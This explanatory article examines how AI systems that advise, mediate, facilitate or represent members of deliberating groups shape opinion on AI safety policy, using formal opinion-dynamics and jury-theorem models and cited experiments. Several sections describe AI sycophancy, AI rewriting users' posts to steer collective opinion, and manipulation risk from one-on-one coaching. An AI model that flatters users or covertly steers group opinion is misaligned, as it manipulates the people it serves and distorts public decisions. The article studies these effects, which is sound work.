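# How AI-mediated deliberation and shared AI advisors shape group opinion on AI safety policy

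## The roles AI plays in group deliberation, and how opinion change is measured

AI-mediated deliberation is group discussion in which an AI system summarises, moderates, advises, drafts text or speaks for members. Companies, public bodies and researchers already run such discussions. Some concern AI safety policy, the rules and spending decisions that aim to limit harm from AI, such as requirements for testing, release, liability and oversight.

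Suppose a government asks a panel of five people whether developers should need a licence before they release a frontier model, one of the most capable AI systems of its time. Each member scores the idea from 0 (firmly against) to 10 (firmly for). Between meetings, all five take their questions to the same chatbot. By the last meeting, their scores are much closer together and higher on average. They may have learned more about the issue, or persuaded one another, as groups also do without AI. But the chatbot may also have given all five the same slanted account, which each member then heard confirmed by four colleagues who seemed to have reached it independently.

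### What each role lets the AI change

The panel's chatbot is a shared advisor, meaning one AI system, or separate copies of one model, that several members of the same group consult. It never speaks in the meeting, but it influences the group through what members know when they arrive, including which options they have heard of and which objections they take seriously. The same mistake in its answers can reach all five members.

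A personal assistant helps one member privately, whether or not the others use the same model. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes two jobs for it, teaching the member about the topic and coaching the member to put a view into words. The paper warns that one-on-one coaching builds rapport, which adds a risk of manipulation. When the members' personal assistants all run on one model, they amount to a shared advisor, even if nobody in the group knows it.

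An AI mediator collects members' views and writes statements meant to win the group's agreement. The best-known example, the Habermas Machine, runs a kind of simulated election, as Tessler and colleagues explain. One language model drafts a batch of candidate statements, 32 for instance. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, based on what that member wrote. A voting rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings, the members criticise it, and the cycle can repeat. The members never talk to each other directly, so the outcome depends heavily on the models and the voting rule. A compromise that the first model fails to draft cannot win. The second model may misread people who write in non-standard English and so get their rankings wrong. The voting rule is the easiest part to inspect, and designers can set it to give minorities more weight.

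An AI facilitator takes part in a live discussion by recapping, asking questions or managing turns, which affects who speaks and when the group feels finished. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) built a facilitator that followed a three-person chat and scored three possible moves from 0 to 100: a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, or a devil's-advocate message. It made the highest-scoring move only if the score passed 70. The 138 groups had to pick the best of three job candidates, and each member held some facts that the other two lacked. The AI did not know the right answer. Of the 46 groups in each condition, 26 chose correctly when the AI wrote to the whole group, 26 when each member had a private facilitator, and 15 when there was no AI.

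Both versions also more than quadrupled the odds of a unanimous vote. An AI with no information about the question can evidently make group members agree more just by influencing how they deliberate. Unanimity was useful in that task because there was a right answer and a bonus for groups that agreed on it, but a licensing panel has neither.

Real systems combine these roles. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that let a junior member, outnumbered by three seniors, send dissent privately to an AI. The AI reworded the dissent and posted it among counterarguments it had generated itself, so that the seniors could not tell which came from the junior. Across 24 groups, the juniors participated more but felt less safe, which the designers had not expected.

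Of these roles, the AI representative takes over the most from the person. It interviews them and then argues for them in a discussion, usually with other agents. *Habermolt* (2026) argues for this role on the grounds that a mediator can digest thousands of opinions, but people must still read, write and come back as the discussion moves on. A representative does that work for them and makes most of the choices about what to say. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), agents divided AI safety budgets on behalf of simulated people in 5,947 deliberations. Several factors unrelated to the merits of a person's view brought the final budget closer to that person's wishes. It came closer when the person's agent was instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state the desired numbers outright, when the agent spoke later, and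 when it ran on Claude Opus 5 rather than one of the four other models tested.

These five roles are a coarse classification. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) found 17 patterns of human–AI division of labour in 113 papers, and showed on clinical cases that switching the pattern can change both the model's output and the decision. A result about an AI mediator therefore does not necessarily apply to a shared advisor, even when both use the same model.

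### Convergence, extremity and steering

Convergence is a fall in the spread of members' opinions during deliberation. Extremity is the distance of an opinion from the midpoint of its scale. Steering is a change the AI causes in a group's decision, whether or not agreement changes. The word "polarization" makes the first two easy to confuse, because some writers use it for a population splitting apart and others for a group moving together toward one end of the scale. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey that lists nine definitions of the term.

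Suppose the five panellists start at 5, 6, 6, 7 and 8. Their mean is 6.4, and their standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 1.02. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. The average distance from the midpoint, 5, is 1.4. The table compares these starting positions with four possible endings, with the members in the same order in every row.

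| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Average distance from 5 | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: 5, 6, 6, 7, 8 | 6.4 | 1.02 | 1.4 | |
| After: 8, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 8.2 | 0.40 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| After: 6, 6, 6, 7, 7 | 6.4 | 0.49 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| After: 7, 7, 6, 6, 6 | 6.4 | 0.49 | 1.4 | −0.5 |
| After: 2, 6, 7, 9, 10 | 6.8 | 2.79 | 3.0 | 0.9 |

A panel that ends at 8, 8, 8, 8, 9 has become both more alike and more extreme. One that ends at 6, 6, 6, 7, 7 is more alike and no more extreme. At 2, 6, 7, 9, 10 the members have moved apart. The group mean rises by only 0.4 in that case, while the average member ends up more than twice as far from the midpoint, so a study that reported only the mean would miss nearly everything that happened. (Some researchers divide by one less than the number of people when they compute spread, which gives 1.14 for the starting scores. The percentage change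 comes out the same either way.)

Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, shows whether people kept their places relative to each other. Take every pair of members and check whether the two stand in the same order before and after:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) ÷ all pairs

Five people make ten pairs. A tau of 1 means that no pair changed order, and −1 means that every pair did. To handle ties, Goyal and colleagues add a tiny random number to each person's answers, using the same number before and after, so two people who tie both times count as keeping their order. If two people start with different scores and end with the same one, their final order is random, and the table averages over the possible orders. This is why narrowing the panel's scores to 6, 6, 6, 7, 7 gives a tau of 0.7. If members could give fractional scores and everyone moved exactly halfway to the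 mean, tau would be 1.

The two middle endings contain the same five numbers, so measures of mean, spread or extremity can't distinguish them. In the one with a tau of 0.7, people moved toward the centre and kept roughly the same rank order. In the other, the most doubtful members became the most supportive, and the most supportive became less so. Goyal and colleagues interpret this reordering as a sign that people reconsidered the question, whereas convergence without it might only be conformity. This interpretation is reasonable, but it has a large weakness, because careless answers also change the order.

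None of the columns shows whether the AI steered a panel. A panel whose mean rises from 6.4 to 8.2 might have risen just as much without the chatbot. To detect steering, researchers need to randomly assign comparable groups to deliberate with the AI, without it, or with a different one. If panels with the chatbot rise by 1.8 on average and panels without it rise by 1.2, the AI accounts for 0.6 of the rise. The AI may also have influenced a panel that stays at 6.4, since that panel might have risen to 8 without it. Researchers also need to look across many groups, because fifty panels that consult the same model could each keep a healthy spread of opinion while their means all drift in the same direction.

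When the outcome is a budget, the same ideas need a different measure. Anthis and colleagues add up the line-by-line differences between a person's preferred split and the group's final split, halve the total and subtract it from 100. Someone who wants 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent for four priorities, and gets 25 per cent for each, scores 80.

### Groups without AI: polarization and its two explanations

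The comparison with unaided groups matters because discussion can change opinions even without AI. When people who lean the same way talk together, on average they come out leaning further in that direction, which psychologists call group polarization. Sunstein (1999), in *The Law of Group Polarization*, traces this finding to experiments in which James Stoner gave management students a dozen dilemmas about risk. Twelve of thirteen groups settled on riskier choices than their median member had made alone. In their private opinions, 39 per cent of the students shifted toward risk, 16 per cent shifted toward caution, and the rest did not change.

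Later experimenters found that some dilemmas, such as whether to marry, reliably made groups more cautious. Groups shifted further in the direction they already leaned, and the shift was larger when the initial lean was stronger. Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni studied the subject in 1969 and, according to EBSCO, found that polarization is likely whenever a topic engages the participants personally. Chicago Booth's *Polarization* gives the rule of thumb that, on a scale from 0 to 8, a group with a median of 6 will usually end at 7, and one with a median of 3 will usually end at 2.

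Sunstein's *Group Polarization and 12 Angry Men* describes the evidence closest to regulation, an experiment in Colorado. After talking among themselves, liberals who favoured a climate treaty favoured it more strongly, and conservatives who had been slightly negative about it became strongly opposed. By the same logic, we should expect a licensing panel that starts at 6.4 to finish higher even without AI.

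Two explanations have lasted, according to Macmillan's *Group Decision Making*, a textbook chapter that cites Daniel Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis. The first is persuasive arguments. Members of a group that leans toward licensing know more arguments for it than against it, but each member has thought of only some of them. When they share their arguments, everyone hears new ones, most of which favor licensing.

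The second explanation is social comparison. People like to see themselves as leaning slightly further than their group in the direction it favours. When they learn that others hold more extreme views than they had assumed, they shift further to keep that relative position. Sunstein reports that showing people one another's positions, with no discussion, produces a shift about half as large as discussion does. This seems to be good evidence for social comparison, but it isn't decisive, because another person's position is also a hint about what is true.

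In a like-minded group both accounts predict the same thing, so researchers turned to groups that split evenly. Social comparison theory predicts that the two camps will move further apart, while persuasive arguments theory predicts that they will move closer together because each hears arguments it had not considered. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments with 455 undergraduates. The camps moved sharply toward each other, and this effect was much larger than the ordinary polarization that also appeared. Sunstein notes that opinions moved most on obscure questions of fact and least on familiar public disputes such as capital punishment, presumably because people had already heard the arguments. Most people have argued far less about frontier AI licences than about the death penalty, which suggests that their opinions on licences should move fairly easily.

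Sanders and Baron argued in 1977 that arguments mainly facilitate opinion shifts that social comparison motivates. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* replies that arguments are an adequate explanation by themselves. Sunstein finds strong support for both mechanisms. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) added repetition as a further cause. People who repeatedly state their own view become more extreme, and more so in groups whose members repeat each other's arguments. An AI facilitator that recaps the discussion also repeats arguments, but this finding doesn't establish whether its recaps have the same effect as repetition by group members.

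Groups can shift in directions their starting opinions would not predict, even without AI, which makes it harder to tell whether an AI has steered them. In mock-jury research that Sunstein describes, deliberation raised punitive damage awards above the median juror's figure even when jurors had started low. Jurors who wanted higher awards had the easier case to argue ("we need to send a signal"). Debates about AI risk may well contain a similar imbalance, in one direction or the other.

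### Why deliberative polls often come out differently

The deliberative poll, a method associated with the political scientist James Fishkin, is designed to estimate what the public would think if it had time and good information. Organisers survey a representative sample and give participants balanced briefing material. Participants then discuss proposals in small moderated groups, question a panel of experts and answer the survey again. Better designs also survey a control group twice, with no briefing or deliberation in between.

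Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, examined 2,601 group-issue pairs from 21 such polls. They looked for convergence, for movement of the group mean toward the nearer extreme, and for movement toward the views of men, the better educated and the better off. They found no strong or consistent tendency toward any of these, only slight convergence and moderation. Results in the wider literature are more mixed, however. Goyal and colleagues cite a review of eighty papers on deliberation and polarization that split about evenly between increases and decreases in polarization.

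Sunstein, who did more than most to publicise group polarization, accepts that Fishkin's groups do not systematically polarize. He attributes this to the briefing material, in which a third party supplies arguments for each side, whereas participants in the classic experiments supplied every argument themselves. Mixed membership must help too, given what happens in evenly split groups. Since the polls change these features together, they cannot show how much each one contributes. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* (Esterling, Fung and Lee, 2019) addresses a related problem, using a statistical method to measure persuasion within small groups in a large randomised deliberation.

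Studies of how deliberation changes opinion need a control group, because answers can converge when people simply take the same survey twice. In 2022, Meta helped to run a poll in which 6,342 people in 32 countries deliberated about rules for the metaverse, a set of shared virtual worlds. Goyal and colleagues compared them with 6,101 people who only took the survey twice. On the median question, the variance of opinion fell by 4.0 per cent among those who deliberated and by 6.8 per cent among those who did not. Without the control group, researchers would have attributed the convergence to the discussion.

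Deliberation mostly made the results more varied. Variance rose on 28 of the 71 questions, compared with 2 in the control group. Median tau was 0.248 with deliberation and 0.296 without. The control figure is already low, so most of the reshuffling happened without discussion, although deliberation added some on 69 of the 71 questions. A later poll on generative AI showed the same extra reshuffling. In both polls, software managed the speaking queue, so the participants had a simple automated facilitator and the control group did not. The comparison cannot separate the facilitator's effect from that of the briefings, the experts or the discussion.

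Goyal and colleagues also had a language model rate 6,232 statements from a third poll, on political and climate reform in the United States. In rooms where participants voiced more support for a proposal, members moved toward it, including those who had said nothing about it. The link was stronger where speakers backed their views with examples. Whether an argument was new to the room made no detectable difference, which doesn't fit well with the persuasive-arguments account, because it gives new arguments a special role. The evidence is correlational, and participants who are already warming to a proposal will naturally speak well of it.

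If the supply of arguments accounts for even half of the shift in a group's opinion, the licensing panel's chatbot matters more than its silence in the meeting suggests, because it has replaced the briefing book. Organisers can check a briefing book for balance before anyone reads it, but the chatbot's five conversations are private, and each depends on what the member asked. If the conversations all lean the same way, the persuasive-arguments account predicts that the panel will converge on a more extreme position. If each conversation gives the member more reasons for what they already believed, the panel's disagreements could become more entrenched instead.

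## Formal models of one advisor consulted by many members

Simple algebra shows when a chatbot that every panellist consults in private will bring their opinions closer together and when it will move them further apart. It also shows how the panel's joint conclusion can get worse while each member's own judgement gets better. The models are not specific to AI safety policy, and the weights in the examples, which represent how much people rely on chatbots, are illustrative rather than measured.

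### The same advice for everyone

Take a question with a true answer, such as how many months a licence requirement would delay a typical release. Each of n members has an estimate that misses the truth by a random error. These errors are independent of each other, average out to zero and have variance s². The advisor's estimate has its own random error, with variance t², and also a bias b, a consistent lean that remains however often someone asks. Each member puts weight w on the advice:

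new estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × advice

When all members hear the same advice and give it the same weight w, the advice cancels out of the difference between any two members' opinions. Their opinions end up (1 − w) times as far apart as they began, regardless of how good the advice is.

The group mean behaves differently. Averaging over n members cancels much of their own random error, but it can't cancel the advisor's, because all of them have taken in the same one:

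bias of the group mean = wb

variance of the group mean = (1 − w)²s²/n + w²t²

The table works this out for nine members with s = 3 months, w = 0.4 and no bias.

| Advice | Error variance of one member | Standard deviation between members | Error variance of the group mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| One shared advisor, t = 3 | 4.68 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Nine independent advisors, t = 3 | 4.68 | 2.16 | 0.52 |
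| One shared advisor, t = 1 | 3.40 | 1.80 | 0.52 |

When the shared advisor is about as accurate as a member, each member's error variance nearly halves, from 9 to 4.68, but the error variance of the group mean rises from 1.00 to 1.80. Nine independent advisors of the same quality would have cut the group figure to 0.52. Members could not tell from their own results whether the advisor was shared, because their individual error variance is 4.68 either way.

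A member who wants the most accurate personal estimate should give this advisor a weight of 0.5. But the group's mean is most accurate when members give it a weight of only 0.1, because the group already has nine independent estimates and the advisor adds one more.

The smaller spread also makes the group look more reliable than it is. An observer who treated the nine final estimates as independent would calculate the standard error of their mean as 0.6 months (1.8 divided by the square root of 9), but the true figure is 1.34 months.

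An accurate advisor reverses the result. With t = 1, the variance of the group mean falls to 0.52, the same as with nine independent advisors with t = 3. Group size also matters, because the term w²t² does not shrink as members join. At a weight of 0.4, an advisor with t = 3 makes the group mean more accurate in groups with fewer than four members and less accurate in larger ones. With t = 1, the break-even size is 36. These figures assume that the advisor is unbiased. For the group of nine, a bias of about 1.7 months would cancel the gain from consulting the more accurate advisor.

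Bias also explains why nine separate chats with one model are not equivalent to nine independent advisors. Averaging the chats' answers evens out their random variation but leaves the bias b, which they all share. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a paper on correlated errors in AI forecasts, describes AI assistance as a new form of social influence because many people privately consult a single source. Pooling the results of fifty panels that received the same advice would also leave the advisor's error unchanged.

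### Different advice for each member

Chatbots respond to what each user writes, so a shared model need not send a shared message. Sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with whatever its user already thinks, makes the messages differ in a systematic way. Suppose the advisor takes each user's deviation from the group mean, multiplies it by k and adds it to a message that is otherwise the same for everyone. The spread between members then changes by the factor

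(1 − w) + wk

With k = 0, the model reduces to the shared advisor. With k = 1, the advisor repeats each person's position back and the spread stays the same. With k = 1.5 and w = 0.4, the factor is 1.2, so the group's positions end up 20 per cent more spread out than they started.

An advisor can therefore be sycophantic and still bring people's opinions closer together. With k = 0.5, the message leans toward each user, yet the spread falls by 20 per cent. The spread widens only if k is above 1, meaning that the advisor exaggerates its users' differences. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that a measurably sycophantic chatbot pulled choices together by 0.22 standard deviations, so ordinary chatbots should not be assumed to exaggerate differences in this way.

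A chatbot will not usually know the group mean, so it might instead exaggerate each user's distance from the middle of the scale. The group's average then moves as well. With k = 1.5 and w = 0.4, the licensing panel's scores of 5, 6, 6, 7 and 8 become 5, 6.2, 6.2, 7.4 and 8.6. The panel becomes more extreme without any discussion among its members, as the mean rises from 6.4 to 6.7 and the spread widens by a fifth.

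Sycophancy can also make people more certain of what they already believe. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) models a user who reasons perfectly from the evidence but wrongly assumes that the chatbot's examples come from the world at large. The user tells the chatbot a hypothesis, and the chatbot replies with examples that would be typical if that hypothesis were true. Each user becomes more certain as confirming examples accumulate, but the average belief in each hypothesis across users stays exactly the same, so the population gets no closer to the truth. In a test with 557 people, those who received random examples found a hidden number rule five times as often as those who used an unmodified chatbot.

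Greater certainty could be worse for a panel than a wider spread of positions. Two members at 4 and 8 may still be there after a week of private chats with the advisor, and a survey of their positions would show no effect. But if each is now much surer, each will put less weight on what the other says at the next meeting.

### Repeated rounds with an advisor that never updates

Panels usually meet more than once. In the DeGroot model, a standard description of repeated discussion, each person's new opinion in every round is a weighted average of the opinions they hear. Now add an advisor whose view never changes. If members put 10 per cent of their weight on it in each round and the rest on the group's average opinion, the gap between the group mean and the advisor's view shrinks by a tenth each time:

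gap after r rounds = 0.9^r × starting gap

After 7 rounds, 48 per cent of the initial gap between the group's mean and the advisor's position is left, and after 20 rounds, 12 per cent. If the licensing panel starts with a mean of 6.4 and its chatbot consistently favours a 9, the mean reaches 7.8 after 7 rounds and 8.7 after 20. Giving the chatbot less weight slows this shift but doesn't prevent it. The members keep moving towards the chatbot's fixed position because they count it again in every round, even though it has given them no new information since the first.

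This probably overstates the effect, because people may stop consulting an advisor that repeats itself, and they rarely let go of their own first opinion entirely. The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds that attachment. As *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), a survey of such models, explains, each person keeps some weight on an innate opinion, and a person who puts all their weight there never moves. The advisor is in effect such a person. If members put weight λ on their starting opinions each round and divide the remainder as before, giving a share v to the advisor, then

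share of the gap left in the long run = λ ÷ [1 − (1 − λ)(1 − v)]

With v = 0.1, the group mean moves 47 per cent of the way to the advisor's view when λ = 0.1, but only 19 per cent when λ = 0.3. Even modest attachment to first opinions (λ) therefore greatly limits how far the advisor moves the group, which gives organisers a reason to have members write down their views before they open the chatbot.

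The same equation describes an AI that rewrites what people say to each other. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, modelled a social network in which an AI edits users' posts, shifting each one part of the way toward a position the AI treats as neutral. Mathematically, the AI acts as an "invisible neighbor" of every user who always holds that position. If each edit covers 10 per cent of the distance and λ is 0.1, average opinion eventually moves 47 per cent of the way, 4.7 times as far as after one round of edits. Under their assumptions, which include equal attachment (λ) for everyone and evenly balanced influence, the network amplifies an edit of this size whenever λ is below about 0.47.

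They then ran simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, using opinion shifts measured in one language model's edits. When 60 per cent of users adopted the AI for posts on abortion, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. It was largest when opinion started almost evenly balanced and the AI favoured the minority side. A policy panel whose members let an AI polish their contributions meets the model's conditions fairly well, but it will not have time to reach the long-run result. After three rounds with v = λ = 0.1, the panel's mean opinion would have moved 22 per cent of the way to that result.

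Some AI systems do learn from the people who consult them. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds such an AI to the DeGroot model. The AI takes a weighted average of everyone's current beliefs, blends it with its own previous output and feeds the result back to the group. It may give more weight to people who write more or are more visible online. An AI that summarises a discussion for its participants has the same structure. Beliefs still converge to a single value, and the paper examines how far that value lies from the average of everyone's original information.

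The model's main result is that when the AI updates slowly, its output retains what people believed before they influenced each other, and some choices of weights improve the outcome across a broad range of social networks. When it updates too quickly, no choice of weights does this, because the AI mostly takes in beliefs that it has already shaped. In the model, replacing several topic-specific aggregators with one global aggregator also makes learning worse on at least one topic. A panel could apply this by using separate sources for the legal, technical and economic parts of a licensing proposal, provided that those sources do not run on the same AI model.

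*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) proves that neither the DeGroot nor the Friedkin–Johnsen model can move any opinion outside the range of the starting opinions. If the panellists start between 5 and 8 and the advisor is at 7, nobody can reach 9. These averaging models can explain convergence and steering, but not a group that ends up further out than both its most extreme member and its advisor. A sycophantic advisor with k above 1 could produce that result, as could members who mistake one argument for several.

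### One argument, counted several times

Suppose a listener gives even odds to the claim that licences would prevent a serious accident. The listener then hears an argument they would be three times as likely to hear if the claim were true as if it were false. Hearing it once should move the listener to odds of 3:1, a probability of 75 per cent.

Now three members each get this argument from the same chatbot and repeat it at the meeting. The second and third repetitions add no evidence, so the listener should stay at 75 per cent. A listener who takes them for three independent arguments triples the odds three times, to 27:1, and arrives at 96 per cent. This is correlation neglect, which means treating opinions from a common source as if they were independent. It can happen even if no speaker lies or exaggerates and nobody was at 96 per cent before the meeting. The listener's arithmetic would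 be correct if the three members had found independent arguments of that strength.

This mechanism needs no new arguments, unlike the persuasive-arguments account of group polarization. It would therefore fit Goyal and colleagues' finding that novelty made no detectable difference, but so would many other explanations.

*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) tested whether people make this mistake when they know exactly where their information comes from. Participants, mostly students in Bonn, guessed how many items were in an imaginary container and earned more for accurate guesses. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw A's estimate and the averages of A and B, A and C, and A and D. Since the second group knew A's estimate, they could work out the other three, so both groups had the same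 information.

In one task the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Someone who simply averages those numbers gets 9.88, because A's high estimate is in all of them. The experimenters measured this error with a naivety score χ, from 0 for someone who undoes the overlap completely to 1 for someone who ignores it:

belief = average of all four + (3/8) × χ × (A's estimate − average of the other three)

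The median score was 0.68 among participants who saw overlapping messages and 0.05 among those who saw the separate estimates. Most people either corrected almost fully for the overlap or nearly ignored it. Tripling the stakes made participants take longer but did not reduce the error. If the listener at the meeting counted each repetition as 0.68 of a new argument, the 3:1 argument would raise their probability estimate to about 93 per cent.

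However, that calculation goes beyond what the experiment showed. The experiment shows that people give a repeated source too much weight, which in a guessing task pulls them toward whatever that source reported, moderate or extreme. Their guesses were still right on average but varied too much. Repetition makes opinions more extreme only when the repeated message is evidence for one side and listeners accumulate it, as they do in a debate.

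Correlation neglect also depends heavily on the setting. With only two computers and one overlapping message, the median score fell to 0.00. Some neglect returned when the two computers' information was spread over more messages. When participants saw the overlapping and separate versions of the task together, most gave the correct answer. People evidently can do the arithmetic once they notice the overlap. Noticing it is harder in a real panel, because members may not know who asked the chatbot what. The experiments suggest asking members to say which of their arguments came from an AI, as a simple precaution.

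### Majority votes and several AI advisors

The classic model of a panel that ends with a vote is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. It concerns majority votes between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right and voters err independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Nine people who are each right 70 per cent of the time produce a correct majority 90 per cent of the time.

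Suppose each member copies a shared advisor with a probability of 40 per cent and otherwise relies on their own judgement. If the advisor is right 80 per cent of the time, the average member's accuracy rises from 70 to 74 per cent, but the majority's falls from 90 to 85 per cent. If each of the nine members had an independent advisor of the same quality, the majority's accuracy would rise to 94 per cent. The loss occurs because, when the shared advisor is wrong, each member is right only 42 per cent of the time, and in those cases a larger group is more likely to get the answer wrong. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy approaches the advisor's 80 per cent. For members who are right 70 per cent of the time alone, this limit applies once they copy the advisor more than about 29 per cent of the time.

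In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List trace this problem to the theorem's independence assumption. The assumption rules out any common influence on the votes that comes after the true state of the world, but in courtrooms and many expert panels every vote depends on one shared body of evidence. That shared evidence also makes the voters competent. In *Jury Theorems* (2016), Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that the theorem's two premises, independence and competence, are in fundamental tension. A good chatbot illustrates this tension, because the advice that makes each voter more competent also makes their votes less independent.

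*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) examines how often a user who consults several independent AIs instead of one would see them visibly split, with at least two advisors on each side. With 20 advisors that are each 90 per cent accurate, the majority is almost certainly right, yet the user sees a split 61 per cent of the time. If accuracy is below 80 per cent, adding advisors eventually makes a visible split more likely than a correct majority. This happens from 14 advisors onward at 70 per cent accuracy, and from 6 at 60 per cent. A user who treats disagreement as a sign of failure would therefore often reject good advice.

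Agreement among advisors may mislead users more than disagreement does. Three independent advisors that are each 70 per cent accurate are all wrong 2.7 per cent of the time, but three copies of one such advisor that always give the same answer are all wrong 30 per cent of the time. A user who sees three matching answers cannot tell from them whether the advisors are independent. Models from different companies also tend to give similar answers, so using three companies' models may still leave the chance that all three are wrong well above 2.7 per cent.

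In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 348 participants make predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, with advice from one, three or five AIs that were each 70 per cent accurate. Participants made better decisions with three AIs than with one, but five brought no further improvement. They relied too heavily on the AIs when these largely agreed. A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement left people confused. The advisors were simple statistical models with explanations written by a language model. Participants worked alone, so the experiment did not test what happens when members bring such advice to a meeting.

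Minutes may not show why members agreed. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (Wang, 2026) describes a simulated case in which two reviewers produce the same public record whether they share a source of error or one copies the other. Blind review distinguishes the two explanations because it prevents copying but leaves shared errors in place. In a panel that uses one chatbot, private ballots would therefore stop members from copying each other but would not correct a mistake they had all picked up from the AI.

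### When members already share errors

All these calculations assume that members' errors are independent, so a shared advisor can only add correlation. Real people often make the same mistakes even without a shared advisor. *Tool and tutor* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied this in two experiments in which medical trainees classified lung scans as benign or malignant. The predictive AI they used was right on 25 of the 30 scans.

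In the second experiment, one group of 80 trainees had the AI for the first 15 scans and then did the last 15 alone. They got 87.7 per cent of those last scans right, compared with 77.8 per cent for trainees who never had the AI. For each scan a trainee got wrong, the researchers also counted how many others in the same group got it wrong, and the average fell from 31.9 to 18.4. In simulated committees of three, majority votes were right 93.2 per cent of the time after early AI use and 82.1 per cent without it.

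Some fall in common errors was to be expected, because people who make fewer errors automatically share fewer. If errors had been spread at random across the scans, the two averages would have been about 17.5 and 9.7. The actual averages are 1.8 and 1.9 times as high, so the remaining errors overlapped about as much as before, relative to chance. In the first experiment, however, the overlap did fall for trainees who had the AI while they diagnosed, from 1.8 times the chance level to 1.3. Neither result supports the assumption that a shared AI always makes judgements more correlated.

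The likely reason is that the trainees had been making the same mistakes on the same hard scans, and the AI corrected many of them. The trainees also used the AI's advice selectively, whereas the basic model gives good and bad advice the same weight. In the second experiment, they departed from the AI's classification 76 per cent of the time when it was wrong and 14 per cent when it was right.

If the errors of any two members have correlation r, the variance of the nine members' unaided mean in the earlier example is 1 + 8r. The equally fallible shared advisor worsened the mean when r was 0, but it improves the mean once r exceeds about 0.16, provided its own errors are unrelated to the members'. The correlation could easily be higher than that among panellists who read the same newspapers and come from similar professions. But a language model trained on much the same material may share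 their errors, and then it would help less.

The timing of the AI's analysis also mattered. Trainees who saw it only during a training workshop became more accurate, but their committees fell slightly further short of the accuracy they would have reached if members' errors had been independent. The gap was 6.4 percentage points in the first experiment, compared with 5.1 without AI. The trainees were novices working alone on questions with known answers, and the committees were simulated. A chatbot that explains a policy before members have formed their own views may be more like the workshop than like AI help during diagnosis.

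### Questions with no true answer

Many of the questions an AI safety panel decides have no true answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann call the existence of an objectively correct option the main metaphysical assumption of jury theorems. Sasahara and colleagues likewise restrict their results to questions with a ground truth, such as whether two drugs interact, which generally excludes questions such as whether a policy is fair.

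For a pure value question, the error variances in the table, the advisor's accuracy, the best weight to put on the advisor and the probability of a correct majority all lose their meaning. The argument that independent advisors are better because their errors cancel no longer applies either. If members disagree about how much delay is worth accepting for a given reduction in risk, their differences are not errors around a correct figure, so averaging them away is not an improvement in itself.

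The formulas for how opinions move hold even when a question has no true answer. A shared message still shrinks the spread of opinions by the factor (1 − w), a sycophantic one multiplies it by (1 − w) + wk, and an advisor that never updates draws the group toward its own position. Without a true answer, however, "bias" has to be defined against another reference point, such as the decision the same group would have made without the AI. It then measures how much the AI steered the group.

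Correlation neglect still partly applies to moral arguments. Repeating a moral argument does not double-count data about the world, as repeating a factual claim does. But if one chatbot suggested the same moral view to three colleagues, a listener can still conclude that each reached it separately, and may defer to an independent consensus that does not exist.

Most licensing questions involve both facts and values. How long licences would delay releases and how many accidents they would prevent are factual questions, though hard ones, and an accurate shared advisor can improve a panel's conclusions about them. How to trade delay against accidents is a question of values, so even a perfectly informed advisor would narrow the spread of members' views without making them more accurate. A panel that scores the two parts separately can at least see whether its members converged on the facts,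 the values or both.

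## Tests without human participants: what the models say and how simulated groups behave

The formulas do not specify what a chatbot would tell a licensing panel. Researchers can measure part of this without human participants by asking many models the same question. They can also have models play every member of a group and record how the discussion develops.

### The common message on AI risk and AI policy

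The nearest thing to an audit of models' answers on AI safety policy is a study of their answers on AI risk. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The wording came from a survey question that 1,321 AI researchers had answered.

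| | AI models | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation (percentage points) | 4.6 | 23.0 |

The models' answers are so similar that switching to another company's chatbot would barely widen the range of answers a panel hears. Suppose a panel's views were spread like those of the researchers, and every member heard "10 per cent" and gave it a weight of 0.4. The panel's standard deviation would fall from 23 to 13.8 points. Its median would rise from 5 to 7 per cent, while its mean would fall from 16.2 to 13.7. The typical member would therefore become more worried even though the panel's average level of worry fell.

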